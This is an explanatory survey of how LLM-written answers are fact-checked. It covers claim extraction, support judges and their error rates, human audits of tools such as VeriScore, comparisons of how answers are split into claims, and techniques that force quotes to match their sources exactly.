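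EAVer's confidence ratings only partly predicted its accuracy. On a separate set of claims, it correctly judged 85.1% of those it rated high confidence, 67.3% of those it rated medium and 80.4% of those it rated low. Zheng and colleagues attribute the dip at medium confidence to claims that sound familiar but depend on one detail, such as "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922". Web pages mention both the 1921 prize and the 1922 ceremony, so the model can easily take the wrong year. Claims full of rare names are easier because they lead to narrower searches.

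### A human audit of VeriScore

Amatya and colleagues, who used VeriScore to compare five training methods, checked its verdicts by hand. Two of them independently labelled 300 claims using only the evidence provided, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence was inconclusive. Both judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims. For example, VeriScore had extracted bare song titles from one singer's biography and marked them as supported.

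The two annotators agreed with each other on 78% of the claims (Cohen's kappa 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). VeriScore agreed with each annotator separately about as often, on 80% and 75% of the claims. Where the annotators agreed, VeriScore gave the same verdict 84% of the time (kappa 0.65). The 84% is not directly comparable with the 78%, because it excludes every claim on which the annotators disagreed.

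On the undisputed claims, VeriScore was correct on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. In biographies by the untrained model, it accepted 12.0 of 27.6 claims on average, a precision of 43%. If the audit's rates held for these biographies, about 17 of the claims would be supported, and precision would be 62%. This estimate is rough because the audit mixed two kinds of questions and oversampled some kinds of claims, but the gap between 43% and 62% is larger than most differences researchers report between models.

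The audit and Zheng and colleagues' retest differ on what VeriScore gets wrong. The audit's percentages imply that it accepted roughly 7% of the undisputed unsupported claims, whereas the retest found a false acceptance rate of 50%. This is probably partly because Amatya and colleagues labelled claims from short search results like those VeriScore reads, so they mainly tested its judgement. Wan's annotators had passages from whole pages and could search for themselves, and a fuller source can show that a claim is unsupported even when a snippet seems to support it. The retest matched claims by wording, so it may also have paired some that read alike but differ in the detail that matters. A judge's low error rate when it is given the evidence is a poor guide to how well a system will do when it must find the evidence first.

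### The same answer can get different scores

Amatya and colleagues also measured how much VeriScore's results depend on things other than the answer being scored. When they extracted claims twice from the same responses, the two lists were identical for fewer than half of the responses. Some lists contained near-duplicates, such as "a community leader" and "an community leader", and VeriScore gave credit for each.

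The choice of evidence had a much larger effect. When the researchers rechecked biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the untrained model's average precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported, and nearly all of the claims it supported also had web support. The ranking of the models changed too. FActScore relies on Wikipedia, so its scores are not comparable with VeriScore's, even for the same biography.

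The target K also affected the scores. Amatya and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in each of several collections of answers. For one set of biographies, F1@K was 0.442 with a target of 5 claims and 0.331 with a target of 29. Scores can also depend heavily on how researchers treat answers without claims. One model in the study usually replied with a word or two, and its precision on general questions was 0.101 if such answers counted as zero and 0.781 if the researchers left them out.

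Despite these problems, a comparison between two models can still be valid if both are scored with the same extractor, evidence source, judge and K. Amatya and colleagues used paired tests for that reason, though they note that pairing doesn't remove the noise from extraction. Figures from different papers may not be comparable, because these conditions can differ between them.

### The support judge on its own

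Some benchmarks skip claim extraction and source search by giving every judge the same claim and source. Li and colleagues released one, AttributionBench, in 2024, combining existing datasets of claims, sources and human labels. A GPT-3.5 model they trained for the task reached a macro-F1 of only about 80%. They examined more than 300 errors and attributed most to nuances the model missed or to information that the annotators had and the model didn't.

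Tang, Laban and Durrett assembled a similar collection the same year, LLM-AggreFact, to test their judge MiniCheck. They trained MiniCheck on realistic errors that GPT-4 had written for this purpose, which taught it to check every fact in a claim and to combine information from several sentences. MiniCheck matched GPT-4's accuracy with 770 million parameters, which was very small for the time. Both models are now outdated, but the results were early evidence that judging whether a source supports a claim doesn't need the largest model.

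A July 2026 paper by Leung, Lumer and colleagues, *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, supports the same conclusion. They generated a long report on 25 topics, from beekeeping to black holes, with a web page cited for each claim. They then corrupted about 60% of the claims in 19 ways, such as changing a date, reversing cause and effect or citing a page on the wrong topic. One altered claim describes the Taylor series as a finite sum but cites a calculus textbook that describes it as infinite.

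The report yielded 624 pairs of claim and citation. Only 18.4% passed as factually supported, so more than half of the unaltered claims must have failed too. Eight models judged every pair. The error rates in the table were calculated from the published F1, kappa and pass rate, and they match the two false rejection rates that Leung and colleagues report directly, 18.3% for GPT-5.4-mini and 47.0% for GPT-OSS-120B.

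| Judge | F1 on factual support | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 14% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.708 | 10% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.724 | 10% | 19% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.710 | 5% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.750 | 3% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.726 | 3% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.670 | 2% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.649 | 2% | 47% |

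The eight judges' F1 scores range from 0.649 to 0.750. Their 95% intervals all overlap, so Leung and colleagues conclude that no judge is statistically distinguishable from the others. For F1, this conclusion is tentative, because all eight judged the same pairs and a paired test could detect smaller differences. The judges certainly differ in the kinds of error they make.

GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro have almost the same F1, about 0.67. Of about 115 supported claims, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 94 and Gemini 63. Of about 509 unsupported claims, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 71 and Gemini 10. F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of supported claims accepted, FP the number of unsupported claims accepted and FN the number of supported claims rejected. This gives 188/(188 + 71 + 21) for GPT-5.4-mini and 126/(126 + 10 + 52) for Gemini. The formula adds FP and FN together, so a lenient judge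 and a strict one can get the same score.

If the benchmark's error rates carried over to an answer with 27 supported claims and 3 unsupported ones, GPT-5.4-mini would accept about 22.6 of the 30 claims on average and Gemini about 14.9. Measured precision would be 75% with GPT-5.4-mini and 50% with Gemini, while the true precision is 90%. A hospital might prefer Gemini because it is stricter, but someone who has to recheck every rejected claim would not.

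Leniency also matters more when a larger share of the claims are unsupported. In the benchmark, 43% of the claims that GPT-5.4-mini accepted were unsupported, because unsupported claims vastly outnumbered the others. In the 30-claim answer, the figure would be under 2%.

The judges rejected nearly all negated claims and about 86% of the most subtly corrupted ones, which included partial truths and claims that credited the wrong person. They more often erred by rejecting good citations. VeriScore showed the same tendency in Amatya and colleagues' audit. In both cases the judge already had the evidence, whereas the high false acceptance rates come from tests of whole systems.

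A weakness of the benchmark is that six models labelled the pairs before a human reviewer checked their decisions and settled the disagreements. Two of the eight judges tested, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, were among those six models, and Opus 4.6 had the highest F1. Leung and colleagues argue that this overlap doesn't explain their findings about cost and quality. However, a reviewer may look less carefully for mistakes when all six models agree. On the 115 support decisions where the six disagreed, each model matched the human's final label only 43% to 67% of the time.

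### What human labels can show

Annotators agree much better on some tasks than on others. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compared the summaries at the top of Google's search results with the pages they cite. Its two annotators reached a kappa of 0.94 on the verdicts and 0.85 on whether the extracted claims were sound. Two annotators in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) reached 0.83 on about 8,800 small statements before they discussed their differences. Amatya and colleagues' 0.50 is far lower, perhaps because a search snippet often covers only part of a claim and the annotator has to guess the rest. A system that matches the labels 80% of the time would do about as well as a person on VeriScore's task but badly on the Google task.

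Small samples make agreement rates less certain. *LLMpedia* (2026) used GPT-4.1-nano to judge encyclopedia articles written by a language model, and checked the model's judgments on 33 claims per label. Agreement on two of the labels ranged from 87.9% to 93.9%, or 29 to 31 claims out of 33. A result of 29 out of 33 is compatible with a true rate between about 73% and 95%.

Annotators can also agree and still be wrong, since both may overlook the same thing. Researchers can test for this by slipping in claims whose answers they already know. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, did this with PhD-level specialists who were checking AI-written research reports on their own subjects. Some of the hidden claims were genuine and narrow enough to confirm, and the rest contained a planted error, such as a dropped qualifier or a reversed cause. The specialists knew that there would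 be hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four in five of those claims contained a planted error, so rejecting every claim would have been correct 80% of the time. The specialists let through between 24% of the planted errors, if they got every genuine claim wrong, and 49%, if they got every genuine claim right. A good judge scored against labels from experts like these would be marked wrong whenever it caught an error that they had missed.

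Huang and colleagues then changed the task. Whenever an AI checker disagreed with the current label, it had to submit its evidence, and the specialist decided whether its case was stronger than the existing one. After four rounds with increasingly capable checkers, the specialists judged 90.9% of the hidden claims correctly. They were much better at ruling on a specific objection with evidence than at searching the literature unaided. But a checker could also submit a persuasive but wrong objection, and the average accuracy on hidden claims doesn't show how often specialists would accept one.

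## Controlled tests of splitting an answer into claims

A system's agreement with human labels doesn't show whether splitting the answer into claims helped. The splitter may omit facts, add things the answer didn't state or change the meaning of what it keeps, and even a faithful list of claims may not make the judge more accurate. Researchers have tested the splitter by comparing its claims with the original answer, and tested its effect on the judge by changing how they split a text while keeping the same judge.

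### Claimify and how to grade a splitter

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduced a splitter, Claimify, and a set of tests for splitters. Claimify cuts an answer into sentences and gives a language model one sentence at a time, along with the question and some neighbouring sentences.

In the selection stage, the model identifies content that a source could confirm or refute. It drops sentences with no such content and rewrites mixed sentences to keep only the checkable part.

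The disambiguation stage deals with unclear references, such as "next year", and with grammar that allows two readings. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the context shows that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, most readers would choose the second reading, and the model rewrites the sentence accordingly. If the context doesn't resolve the ambiguity, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear. With each of the three models tested, it discarded at most 5.4% of sentences for this reason.

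In the decomposition stage, the model splits what remains into standalone claims. It uses square brackets for words it inferred from the context, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets show a checker that those words did not appear at that point in the answer.

To measure coverage, Metropolitansky and Larson have a model break each sentence into elements and label each one verifiable or unverifiable. "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" has two verifiable elements, the numbers, and one unverifiable element, "iconic". A splitter that returns "The American flag is iconic" and "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes" omits both numbers and keeps the opinion. A cruder test, which checks only whether the splitter detected that the sentence contains a fact, would give this output a perfect score.

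The researchers test decontextualization by checking whether missing context would change a claim's verdict. Suppose John Smith says in a podcast about electric vehicles that he supports government regulation, and the splitter writes "John Smith supports government regulations". The claim makes sense alone, but a checker might reject it after finding that he opposes regulating AI. For each claim c, a model adds as much context as it can to produce c_max, which must imply c. The researchers then search for evidence for both versions and compare the verdicts.

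The claim fails if the verdicts differ, or if both versions pass but the evidence for c doesn't support c_max. The second condition catches claims that pass for the wrong reason. For example, a page about a building architect called John Miller could support the claim that Miller is an architect, when the answer meant Stephen Miller, the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies.

The table shows results for 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. Every splitter used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. DnD is a splitter by Wanner and colleagues.

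| Splitter | Claims that the answer implies | Verifiable elements covered | Unverifiable elements left unstated | Claims that pass the context test (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |

VeriScore's claims were almost always faithful to the answer, but they missed 44% of the verifiable elements. Some of those omissions are deliberate, because VeriScore defines a checkable claim more narrowly. They still matter to a user, because a false statement that never becomes a claim cannot lower the answer's precision. DnD covered the most verifiable elements, but about one in nine of its claims went beyond what the answer said.

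The splitters differed much less on context. With Google as the search engine, fuller context would have changed the verdict on 11.5% of Claimify's claims and on 12% to 13% of the other splitters' claims. Some of these changes came from the search rather than the splitter. For 5.0% of Claimify's claims, the short version failed and the full version passed. The full version implies the short one, so the evidence for the full version would have supported both, and the search for the short version must have missed that evidence.

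Metropolitansky and Larson also removed Claimify's stages one at a time. Its coverage score (macro-F1) fell from 83.7 to 54.4 without selection and to 75.9 without disambiguation. Removing disambiguation made no significant difference on the context test, where one would most expect it to matter. GPT-4o also graded the results, but the researchers checked a sample of 80 sentences by hand and agreed with 97% of its coverage labels.

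### How much context a claim should carry

A claim needs enough context to identify its subject, but each added detail is one more thing that can be wrong. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) studied this conflict in biographies written by language models. One biography says that Liam Neeson first gained recognition in the mid-1990s for his starring role in "Schindler's List", a film directed by Steven Spielberg. The table shows three ways of splitting that sentence. The middle row comes from DnD, and the other two are illustrations.

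| Split | Claims | Score if the judge rejects only the date |
|---|---|---|
| Too coarse | Liam Neeson first gained recognition in the mid-1990s for starring in "Schindler's List", which Steven Spielberg directed. | 0 of 1 |
| Too fine | He gained recognition. / He gained recognition in the mid-1990s. / His recognition was for a starring role. / "Schindler's List" is a film. / (and four more) | 7 of 8 |
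| Adequate | Liam Neeson starred in "Schindler's List". / Steven Spielberg directed "Schindler's List". / Liam Neeson first gained recognition in the mid-1990s, for his role in "Schindler's List". | 2 of 3 |

The film came out in December 1993, so a strict judge might reject "mid-1990s" and accept everything else. The whole coarse claim would then fail, even though the role and the director are correct. The fine split would score 88% because it includes claims that nobody would doubt. For example, one of the four claims not shown is that the mid-1990s were the years around 1995.

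Adding context after splitting can also cause one mistake to be counted several times. For example, an invented biography of Quentin Tarantino includes the sentence "He was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema." Splitting this sentence gives three claims: he was a director, he worked in 1930s cinema, and he was highly influential in directing. Only the second is false. If the splitter then adds his name and the decade to each claim, all three become false.

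Wanner and colleagues give the judge both the small claim and its expanded version, and instruct it to judge only the small claim and use the expanded one as context. This helps when the added context is wrong. When DnD expanded the claim "He began his wrestling career", it used another wrestler's real name for the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera. The judge rejected the expanded claim but accepted the small one when the expanded version was given only as context.

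The method greatly affected the scores of a fixed set of biographies written by 12 language models from 2023 or earlier. Average precision was 33.0% when the judge saw bare claims from an ordinary splitter, 47.7% with DnD's expanded claims, and 51.6% with DnD's pairs. It was 61.5% when a model added context to each sentence before splitting and the judge saw that sentence too. Much of the increase came from making clear who a claim was about. Replacing DnD's bare claims with its expanded ones changed 16% of all verdicts from false to true, and in nearly half of those cases the expansion had replaced a pronoun. Wanner and colleagues did not compare the scores with human labels, so the experiment doesn't show which score is closest to the truth.

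### When a claim no longer matches the answer

Extractors are language models with knowledge from outside the answer, and they may change a statement while rewriting it. Suppose the footbridge answer says the repairs cost £2.1 million, but the council's report says £1.2 million. If the extractor already has information from the council's report, it might write £1.2 million in the claim. The claim would pass, but the reader would still see the wrong figure in the answer. An extractor may also make a statement stronger. If an answer says that rust may have weakened a cable and the claim says that it did, the judge may reject something the answer never asserted.

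Splitting can also drop small words. The original sentence about Neeson says he "first" gained recognition with "Schindler's List", but none of the claims Wanner and colleagues print for it, from any method, keeps that word. A source praising his performance could support every claim about his recognition without showing that he was unknown before.

How often such drift happens depends on the splitter and the text. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the answer it came from. Another 13 were correct but did not make sense on their own, and the model had left out three claims that the answers made.

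This result is compatible with VeriScore missing 44% of elements, though the two look very different. Of the claims VeriScore did write, 99.2% were also faithful. Omissions only show up when someone compares the claims with the original answer. Bouchard and colleagues did look for missing claims, and they probably found few because they used a newer model, a different prompt and easier text. Their answers were biographies and short collections of facts about subjects such as mountains and chemical elements, which contain few ambiguous sentences or causal arguments. With one error in 410, the true rate could still be above 1%, and the claims came from only 15 answers, so they are not independent samples.

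One remedy for drift is to forbid paraphrase. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) tell the extractor to copy each claim exactly as the answer words it, even if the claim seems wrong or contradictory, and not to use outside knowledge or fix anything. They do this to check what the model asserted instead of a "silently corrected" version.

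The same prompt requires standalone sentences, which conflicts with exact copying whenever a sentence begins with "he" or "it". Oukelmoun and colleagues report that false contradictions arise when a pronoun is separated from the name it refers to, and they call this the main bottleneck. Their prompt also caps the list at ten claims, so most of a 24-claim answer would go unchecked. Their system beat comparable ones on three of four datasets, using small models from 2024. They did not compare copying with paraphrasing, so the benefit of copying is plausible but unmeasured.

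A designer could avoid the conflict by storing the copied words next to a standalone version of the claim. A string search could then confirm that the words occur in the answer, as the verbatim check does for quotes. The judge would still need both versions, as in Wanner and colleagues' method, because a pronoun in the copied words doesn't identify anyone by itself.

### When finer claims help the judge

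In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) asked whether splitting improves the final verdict on a text. They compared three splitting methods with no splitting, using judges of different strengths. The table gives balanced accuracy, so guessing scores 50%. WiCE is a set of claims from Wikipedia that comes with its own splitting method, and FELM is a set of ChatGPT answers.

| Text | Judge | No splitting | VeriScore's method | WiCE's method | FActScore's method |
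|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims (WiCE) | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia claims (WiCE) | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers (FELM) | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers (FELM) | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

On the Wikipedia claims, which average 34 tokens (words or parts of words), two of the three splitting methods helped AlignScore, the weaker judge, but all three hurt MiniCheck. On the longer ChatGPT answers, splitting into about five claims helped MiniCheck slightly. FActScore's method, which produced nearly nine claims per answer, lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by more than seven points. Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak judges and hurt strong ones, although VeriScore's method raised GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy by two points.

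They explain the pattern as a trade-off. Let A(k) be a judge's accuracy on text of complexity k. If splitting reduces the complexity from k_o to an average of k_d per claim, the ideal gain is

ΔA = A(k_d) − A(k_o)

A strong judge already handles complex text fairly well, so it gains little from splitting, and each extra claim adds another chance of a bad split, a failed search or a wrong verdict. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, independently, and one rejection fails the whole text, a fully supported text passes 77% of the time with five claims but only 63% with nine. Hu and colleagues combined the judge's scores with a harmonic mean, which reduces the effect of a single error but doesn't eliminate it.

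They also examined cases where the judge was right about the whole text but wrong after splitting. The faults were missing context or logical links, ambiguity, excessive splitting and altered meaning. FActScore's method mostly split too much, while VeriScore's tended to omit context. After a model revised the claims using feedback on these faults, FActScore's method rose from 57.9% to 67.0% on the ChatGPT answers, slightly above the 65.3% without splitting.

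The experiment runs a separate search for each claim but only one for an unsplit text, so splitting changes the evidence as well as the text. The extra searches may account for some of the gains. A checker that already has a quote for every claim would not benefit from those searches.

If the best size for a claim depends on the judge, a program could learn it. In dynamic decomposition, which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model learns when to split a text further, and its reward depends on the judge's confidence. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* compares this with its own approach, which trains the splitter itself. An 8-billion-parameter model first imitates splits written by a model 50 times its size. It then trains on a reward with three parts, for correct formatting, for claims that meet a quality checklist and for leading the judge to the right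 verdict. The last part is

r = 1 − (p̄ − ℓ)²

where p̄ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the judge assigns to the claims, and ℓ is 1 if the original text is supported and 0 if it isn't. A split that leaves the judge confident and right earns nearly 1.

| Splitter | Average number of claims | Balanced accuracy over six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic decomposition | 1.7 | 64.7% |
| FActScore's prompt | 22.9 | 64.3% |
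| VeriScore's prompt | 8.3 | 69.6% |
| New prompt, 8B model, no training | 7.8 | 68.5% |
| New prompt, 405B model, no training | 8.7 | 70.5% |
| New prompt, 8B model, trained | 8.1 | 71.4% |

Very coarse and very fine splits both did badly. Dynamic decomposition used a different judge, so its row isn't strictly comparable with the others. The weakness of checking a whole answer at once is clearest on long Copilot answers, where it accepted 94% of the supported answers but caught only 8% of the unsupported ones. A long unsupported answer usually contains many true statements, and a search based on the whole answer is unlikely to find evidence against the false one.

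The paper's main result for the trained splitter is a macro-F1 of 71.75%, but balanced accuracy is the safer measure. The paper also reports an F1 of 67.6% for dynamic decomposition on the Copilot answers, where it catches only 8% of unsupported answers. Macro-F1 cannot be that high with so few caught, so the 67.6% is probably F1 for supported answers alone, which can be high even when a system accepts most unsupported answers.

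Training on the judge's verdicts alone made the splitter produce fewer, broader claims. On the ChatGPT answers from FELM, the average fell from 5.1 claims to 3.4 and F1 fell from 68.6% to 64.9%, although F1 rose on biographies like those used in training. Training on the full three-part reward gave a higher F1 on both, but its 67.2% on FELM was still below the untrained model's score. When the researchers replaced the judge with one not used in training, the trained splitter beat the untrained one in four of six tests, so it had evidently learned something general about splitting, though some of its advantage was specific to the original judge.

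None of the splitters did well on the long Copilot answers, where balanced accuracy ranged from 50% to 56%. A single overall verdict on an answer with 30 or more claims may be unreliable, however carefully a program splits the answer.

### Splitting the answer, the reference or neither

The size of the claims is only one choice. When a judge has a reference answer to compare with, it can also split the reference. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared four ways of doing the comparison, each in a single call to a model:

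- Split the answer into claims and check each against the reference.
- Judge the whole answer with a rubric that covers correctness, completeness and unsupported detail.
- Split the reference into claims and check whether the answer covers each.
- Split both.

Zhang took 200 questions from each of three datasets and gave the judges two answers per question. One answer was an exact copy of the reference, and the other depended on the dataset. For TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions, it was false. For ASQA, whose questions have several valid readings, it covered only the first half of the readings. For QAMPARI, whose answers are lists, it gave only the first half of the list. The judges had to label each answer supported, partially supported or unsupported, and an answer that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported.

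The table shows the percentage of the 400 answers in each dataset that the judge labelled correctly.

| Dataset | Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Split the answer | 97.5 | 97.75 | 96.25 | 97.5 |
| TruthfulQA | Whole-answer rubric | 97.0 | 96.75 | 93.0 | 94.5 |
| TruthfulQA | Split the reference | 98.5 | 97.25 | 95.5 | – |
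| TruthfulQA | Split both | 98.0 | 98.0 | 96.75 | – |
| ASQA | Split the answer | 77.75 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 71.5 |
| ASQA | Whole-answer rubric | 85.0 | 72.0 | 69.75 | 81.0 |
| ASQA | Split the reference | 97.5 | 93.25 | 86.75 | – |
| ASQA | Split both | 90.0 | 80.25 | 75.5 | – |
| QAMPARI | Split the answer | 97.5 | 92.75 | 95.25 | 96.25 |
| QAMPARI | Whole-answer rubric | 99.25 | 99.75 | 99.25 | 99.5 |
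| QAMPARI | Split the reference | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.75 | – |
| QAMPARI | Split both | 98.25 | 98.75 | 99.25 | – |

On ASQA, splitting the answer scored 7.25 to 15.5 points below the rubric and used more tokens. Nearly all the difference came from incomplete answers. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of them as incomplete when it split the answer, 46.5% with the rubric and 87% when it split the reference. One question asks when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference gives a date in 1923 for the bridge and one in 1928 for its arch, and the incomplete answer gives only the first. A judge that splits this answer confirms its one claim but doesn't check for the missing 1928 date.

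On misconceptions, splitting the answer was at least as accurate as using the rubric for all four judges, and significantly more accurate for Gemini Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One question asks which side of the road you have to drive on. A false answer says the right, but according to the reference it depends on the country. Claude Opus 4.6 rated the false answer unsupported when it split it into claims, but partially supported when it used the rubric. Zhang hypothesizes that checking claim by claim makes a direct conflict harder to overlook.

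Splitting both texts did not combine the strengths of the two methods. On ASQA, it scored higher than the rubric but well below splitting the reference alone.

The prompts may explain part of the ASQA result, because the rubric mentioned completeness and the main prompt for splitting the answer did not. Zhang tested this on 50 ASQA answers with Claude Opus 4.6. A prompt for splitting the answer that also asked about completeness still scored 78%, compared with 88% to 94% for three versions of the rubric.

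Another test on the same answers suggests that the output format matters too. Zhang gave Claude Opus 4.6 the rubric and told it not to split the answer, but required it to fill in lists of supported and unsupported claims. Its accuracy was 80%, close to the 78% for splitting. Neither list has a place for missing points, whereas the normal rubric format does. The evidence is weak because the test used only 50 answers, but asking the judge to list what the answer omits might be an easy improvement.

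The labels limit what the comparison can show because an incomplete ASQA answer may contain no false statement. The test therefore measures how much of the reference an answer covers, which is almost exactly what splitting the reference checks. All the methods accepted at least 94% of the exact copies, but these are much easier to recognise than correct answers in different words.

Zhang also labelled 60 of the answers by hand, using a standard closer to factual correctness. These labels differed from the constructed ones for nine answers, all from ASQA. One of the nine gives 6 December 1865 as the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution. The question asked only for that date, but the answer's constructed label was "incomplete" because the reference also mentions that Congress passed the amendment.

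Those nine answers reversed the ranking. With the constructed labels, splitting the reference was right on 55 to 59 of the 60 answers, depending on the judge, the rubric on 50 to 55 and splitting the answer on 48 to 53. With the hand labels, splitting the answer was right on 54 to 55, the rubric on 52 to 53 and splitting the reference on 50 to 52. The rubric and splitting the answer differ by just one or two answers for each judge. One person did the hand labelling and may not have been blind to the judges' verdicts. Still, the reversal shows that the best method depends on whether an omission counts as an error.

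A reference can also be too strict a standard for answers that models write freely. Zhang had Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each answer 50 ASQA questions and treated all 100 answers as complete. Judges that split the reference accepted only 19% to 36% of them. Some of the answers probably were incomplete, since nobody had checked them, but an answer that sensibly addresses one reading of an ambiguous question will also fail when the reference covers every reading.

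## Experiments that require an exact quote for every claim

No matter how a program splits an answer, the support judge still needs evidence for each claim. If the answer must include quotes, the model that wrote it also chooses that evidence. Software can now prevent or catch nearly all quotes that don't appear in the source, but even strong models often give genuine quotes that establish only part of a claim.

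### Three ways to make a quote exact

The simplest way to require an exact quote is to let the model write it freely, then search for it in the source. Language models write one token at a time, and nothing forces a copied token to match the original. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, had small open models reproduce random strings of characters and passages from contracts, scientific papers and computer code. The models sometimes replaced a token in the middle of a passage with a plausible alternative, and sometimes copied correctly but continued past the end.

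Both mistakes happened where the model was nearly undecided. At each step a model gives every possible token a score, so the researchers could measure the lead of the source token over its strongest rival:

Δ = score of the source token − highest score of any other token

The lead, Δ, was usually large when the model copied correctly. It was slightly negative for most mid-passage errors, and often slightly positive when the model kept copying past the end of the passage. The researchers' system, CopyGen, learns a small correction to Δ for these close cases and raised the share of perfect copies by about 35% in relative terms. A string search catches replaced words but not extra words copied from beyond the passage, since those are in the source too. A few extra words do little harm in a quote used as evidence.

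The search also needs rules for harmless differences between the quote and the source. In their test on medical questions, Zhang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University first look for the quote character for character. If that fails, they put both texts in lower case, replace curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones, and remove surplus spaces, bullets, table markup and reference numbers. If the quote contains an ellipsis, its fragments must appear in the source section in the same order. The program ignores fragments shorter than ten characters, and at least two others must remain.

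Ignoring short fragments creates a loophole. Suppose the council's report says, "The Eldry footbridge is now safe for heavy vehicles." A chatbot could quote this as "The Eldry footbridge is … not … safe for heavy vehicles", and the program would ignore the "not" and accept the quote. This probably had little effect on the results, because ellipses accounted for 7.3% of GPT-4.1-mini's citations and at most 2.1% of any other model's. The other allowances mattered more for weak models. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied 44.8% of its quotes character for character, and the allowances raised its pass rate to 69.0%. For Claude Opus 5, they raised it only from 99.5% to 100%.

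When a quote fails the search, the claim loses its evidence, even if the model found the right passage and got only one word wrong. A second approach prevents the model from writing a wrong word in a quote. DeepMind's GopherCite could do this in 2022. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a version for technical fields such as aircraft maintenance. Their model writes freely until it starts a quote with an opening square bracket. The software then finds every place in the documents where the words quoted so far occur. It sets the probability of every token to zero except the tokens that come next in those places and the closing bracket. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar scheme, in which the model picks a starting token from the input and can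 then only copy the next one or close the quotation.

With this restriction, 98.1% to 100% of quotes were exact for each of three small models on each set of questions. When the models wrote quotes freely, the share fell as low as 37.1%, for Mistral Nemo on one set of medical questions. The few inexact quotes under the restriction seem to occur when the model writes the opening bracket and the next letter as one token, so the software doesn't detect the start of the quote. On average, answers took about twice as long to generate with the restriction.

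The restriction ensures that quotes are exact, but not that the model chooses the right passage. On the medical questions where Mistral Nemo had done badly, the restriction raised the share of exact quotes from 37.1% to 99.2%, but the quotes' overlap with the reference answers fell slightly (F1 0.44 to 0.41). On another medical set, the overlap rose from 0.42 to 0.53. Signé and colleagues also tested NEST, an older system that copies passages mainly to save time. With Llama 3.1, 96% of the passages NEST copied were exact, compared with 84% of freely written quotes, but the copied passages overlapped less with the reference answers (0.24 against 0.37).

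In a third approach, the model outputs a pointer to a passage, and ordinary software copies the text, so the model writes no quotes itself. The developer Simon Willison says Matt Yeung described this pattern as "Deterministic Quoting" before Anthropic offered something similar to developers. According to Anthropic's *Citations* documentation, software splits each document into sentences, the model indicates which sentences support each part of its answer, and the software fills in their text and location. Anthropic guarantees that the pointers are valid and reports that, in its own evaluations, the feature was significantly more likely than prompting alone to cite the most relevant quotes.

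A valid pointer can still lead to the wrong sentence. A string search usually catches a quote that the model wrote out incorrectly, but if the model points to sentence 41 instead of sentence 42, the software copies sentence 41 exactly, and only the support judge can detect that it is about something else. Fixed units also cause problems because a reader can't tell what a sentence such as "It closed two years later" refers to without the surrounding text. Anthropic's citation feature can't cite images or scanned pages without extractable text, and Anthropic warns developers that some requested values may come back without a citation.

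### Fourteen models and four medical guidelines

Inexact quotes were a minor problem for most models in the Johns Hopkins test, which appeared in September 2026. Zhang and colleagues used four American guidelines, which cover heart disease prevention, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. GPT-4o-mini wrote three questions from each of 74 subsections, 222 in all. One asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss the subject with a patient.

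DeepSeek V4 Flash selected the relevant sections for each question once, and all fourteen models received the same selection, so differences in search can't explain differences between the models. In repeated trials, its selections included the subsection the question was based on about 92% of the time. The guidelines contained an answer to every question, and the models usually received the text containing it, so the conditions were favourable.

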